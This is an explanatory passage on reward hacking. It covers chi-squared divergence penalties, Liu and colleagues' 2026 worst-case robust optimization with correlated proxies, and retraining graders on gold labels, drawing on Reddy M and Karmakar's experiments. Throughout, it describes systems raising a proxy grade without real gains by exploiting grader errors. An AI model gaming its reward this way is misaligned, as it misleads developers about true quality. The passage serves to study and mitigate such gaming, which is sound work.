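With heavy-tailed error, a small KL divergence can allow an enormous rise in the grade without any gain in quality. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, χ², instead of KL divergence. Liu, Sun and Zheng explain and extend the method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

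Let w again be the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability. The chi-squared divergence is the variance of w over the original system's outputs. Let a be the rise in the average grade in units of σ_U, and g the true gain in units of σ_V. Both standard deviations and the accuracy ρ are measured over the original system's outputs.

The bound follows from splitting the grade into two parts. In standard deviations from its average, the grade equals ρ times true quality plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder, Y, which has a standard deviation of 1 and doesn't correlate with quality. By the Price equation, training changes the average of any quantity by its covariance with w. Hence

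a = ρg + √(1 − ρ²) · Cov(w, Y).

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which here is √χ². Putting in this largest possible value and solving for g gives

g ≥ (a − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²) / ρ.

If the grade rises by more than the penalty term, true quality must have risen too. This holds whenever grades and quality have finite variances, even if the distributions aren't normal or the errors aren't independent.

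The earlier heavy-tailed example shows why a KL penalty can't give such a guarantee. Training could raise the average grade by 10 points with a KL divergence of 0.04 nats, or of only 0.00007 nats if it targeted much rarer memos with even higher grades. The chi-squared divergence is about 25 in both cases. KL divergence averages the logarithm of w over the new outputs, so a huge w adds little if few outputs have it. The chi-squared divergence is the average of w itself, minus 1, so a huge w adds much more.

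The bound that provides this protection is very cautious. In the normal model at a reliability of 0.5, training to a KL divergence of 2 nats raises quality by 1.41σ_V. The chi-squared divergence at that point is about 54, and the bound guarantees only that quality has fallen by no more than 4.5σ_V. It guarantees a gain only up to about 0.6 nats, and the guaranteed gain never exceeds 0.2σ_V. A developer who trained only as far as the bound allowed would give up most of the available improvement.

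The bound also gives no limit for a system that produces outputs the original would never produce, because χ² is then infinite. A language model gives almost any text some probability, but χ² can still be extremely large. And developers have to estimate both ρ and χ². A rare fault matters less here than in best-of-n sampling, since overlooking the grader's fault would raise the estimate of ρ only from 0.86 to 0.89.

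### The 2026 follow-up

Liu and colleagues asked how bad the true result could be for any true reward that has a given correlation with the grade. They then trained the system to do as well as possible in this worst case. In the notation above, their bound is

g ≥ ρa − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − a²).

The penalty depends on χ² − a² because the part of the reweighting that follows the grade can't also follow something unrelated to it. If the weights rise linearly with the grade, χ² equals a², so the penalty is zero and the guaranteed gain is ρa.

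Suppose each of the eight memos gets a weight of 1 + (grade − 60)/15. Memo A becomes 2.67 times as common, and Memo H, which has the lowest grade, gets a weight of zero. Average quality rises by 6.25 points, exactly as the bound guarantees. Any other set of true qualities with the same spread and the same correlation with these grades would give the same gain, however the errors were distributed. Weights can't be negative, so this works only for fairly gentle reweighting.

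Liu and colleagues tested their method in five settings, including simulated traffic control, a simulated pandemic, and language model training in which a 70-million-parameter model was the grader and an 8-billion-parameter model provided the gold score. Systems trained with their method had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw's penalty, and competitive true rewards.

The comparison somewhat favors the new method because it is judged on the worst case, which is what it maximises. Part of the improvement came from better estimates of w. When Liu and colleagues gave the older method the same estimates, its worst-case results improved too. They also excluded runs in which a system did things the original system had never done, which are exactly the runs where the guarantee fails.

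Nobody yet has a sound way to choose the correlation when true quality is unknown. Liu and colleagues trained systems with several assumed correlations and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for a blood-sugar control simulation. If an organisation assumes too high a correlation, its guarantee doesn't hold. It could measure the correlation on a sample of original memos with trustworthy gold scores, but it often lacks such a sample.

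### Refreshing the grader with gold labels

Clipping and penalties leave the grader's mistakes in place. A developer can correct them by obtaining gold scores for some outputs and retraining the grader on those scores, but how well this works depends heavily on which outputs the developer chooses.

The organisation with the faulty grader would have to check about 1,000 randomly chosen memos to find one with the spurious bonus. If it had experts check the winner from each of ten batches of 2,000 drafts, about nine of the ten winners would have the bonus. A few careful checks of the winners can find the most harmful errors because selection favours the drafts that have them.

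Reddy M and Karmakar found this advantage in their artificial programming task with ten billion possible programs. Retraining the grader on 300 programs it had selected improved later selection more than retraining it on 3,000 random programs. Choosing retraining programs on which several versions of the grader disagreed was hardly better than choosing them at random. Over twelve rounds of selection and retraining, the gold score of the chosen programs reached 0.31 with the simple grader, compared with 0.18 without retraining. With the stronger grader, it reached 0.36, compared with 0.27 without retraining.

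The advantage did not carry over to real code, where 240 labels on selected programs gave no better results than 720 on random ones, and the scores were low in both cases. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that the grader was too weak for its choices to be informative. If the programs a grader scores highest are close to a random sample, training it on labels for them helps little more than training it on labels for random programs.

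In another experiment, with a language-model judge, refreshing brought no measurable gain because the judge's first choice already passed every test on 34 of 40 problems. The method of correction also mattered. When Reddy M and Karmakar showed the judge a record of its past mistakes, the average error of its scores on selected programs rose from 0.35 to 0.40. The error fell to 0.15 when they trained a separate model to predict the test results from the judge's score and features of the program.

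The strongest evidence comes from Reddy M and Karmakar's reinforcement learning experiment. They updated the reward model with real results for 10% of outputs, and the score from running the programs stayed about six times as high as with a fixed reward model. In a control, a language-model judge supplied the same number of new labels. Training with real results did better, so at least part of the benefit came from the quality of the labels, not just from updating the reward model. They also designed an alarm to warn when the reward model was drifting away from real results, but it failed its first test, so developers can't yet rely on such an alarm to show when new labels are needed.

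Programs suit this remedy because running them takes little time or money. The outcome of a decision memo may take a year to appear and may depend as much on luck as on the advice. In the meantime, the organisation could have a panel of independent experts judge the memos, but if they share the reviewers' taste for confident prose, retraining will preserve that error. The organisation should also send the panel some memos that the grader rejected, since checking only the selected memos won't reveal good ones that the grader scored too low.
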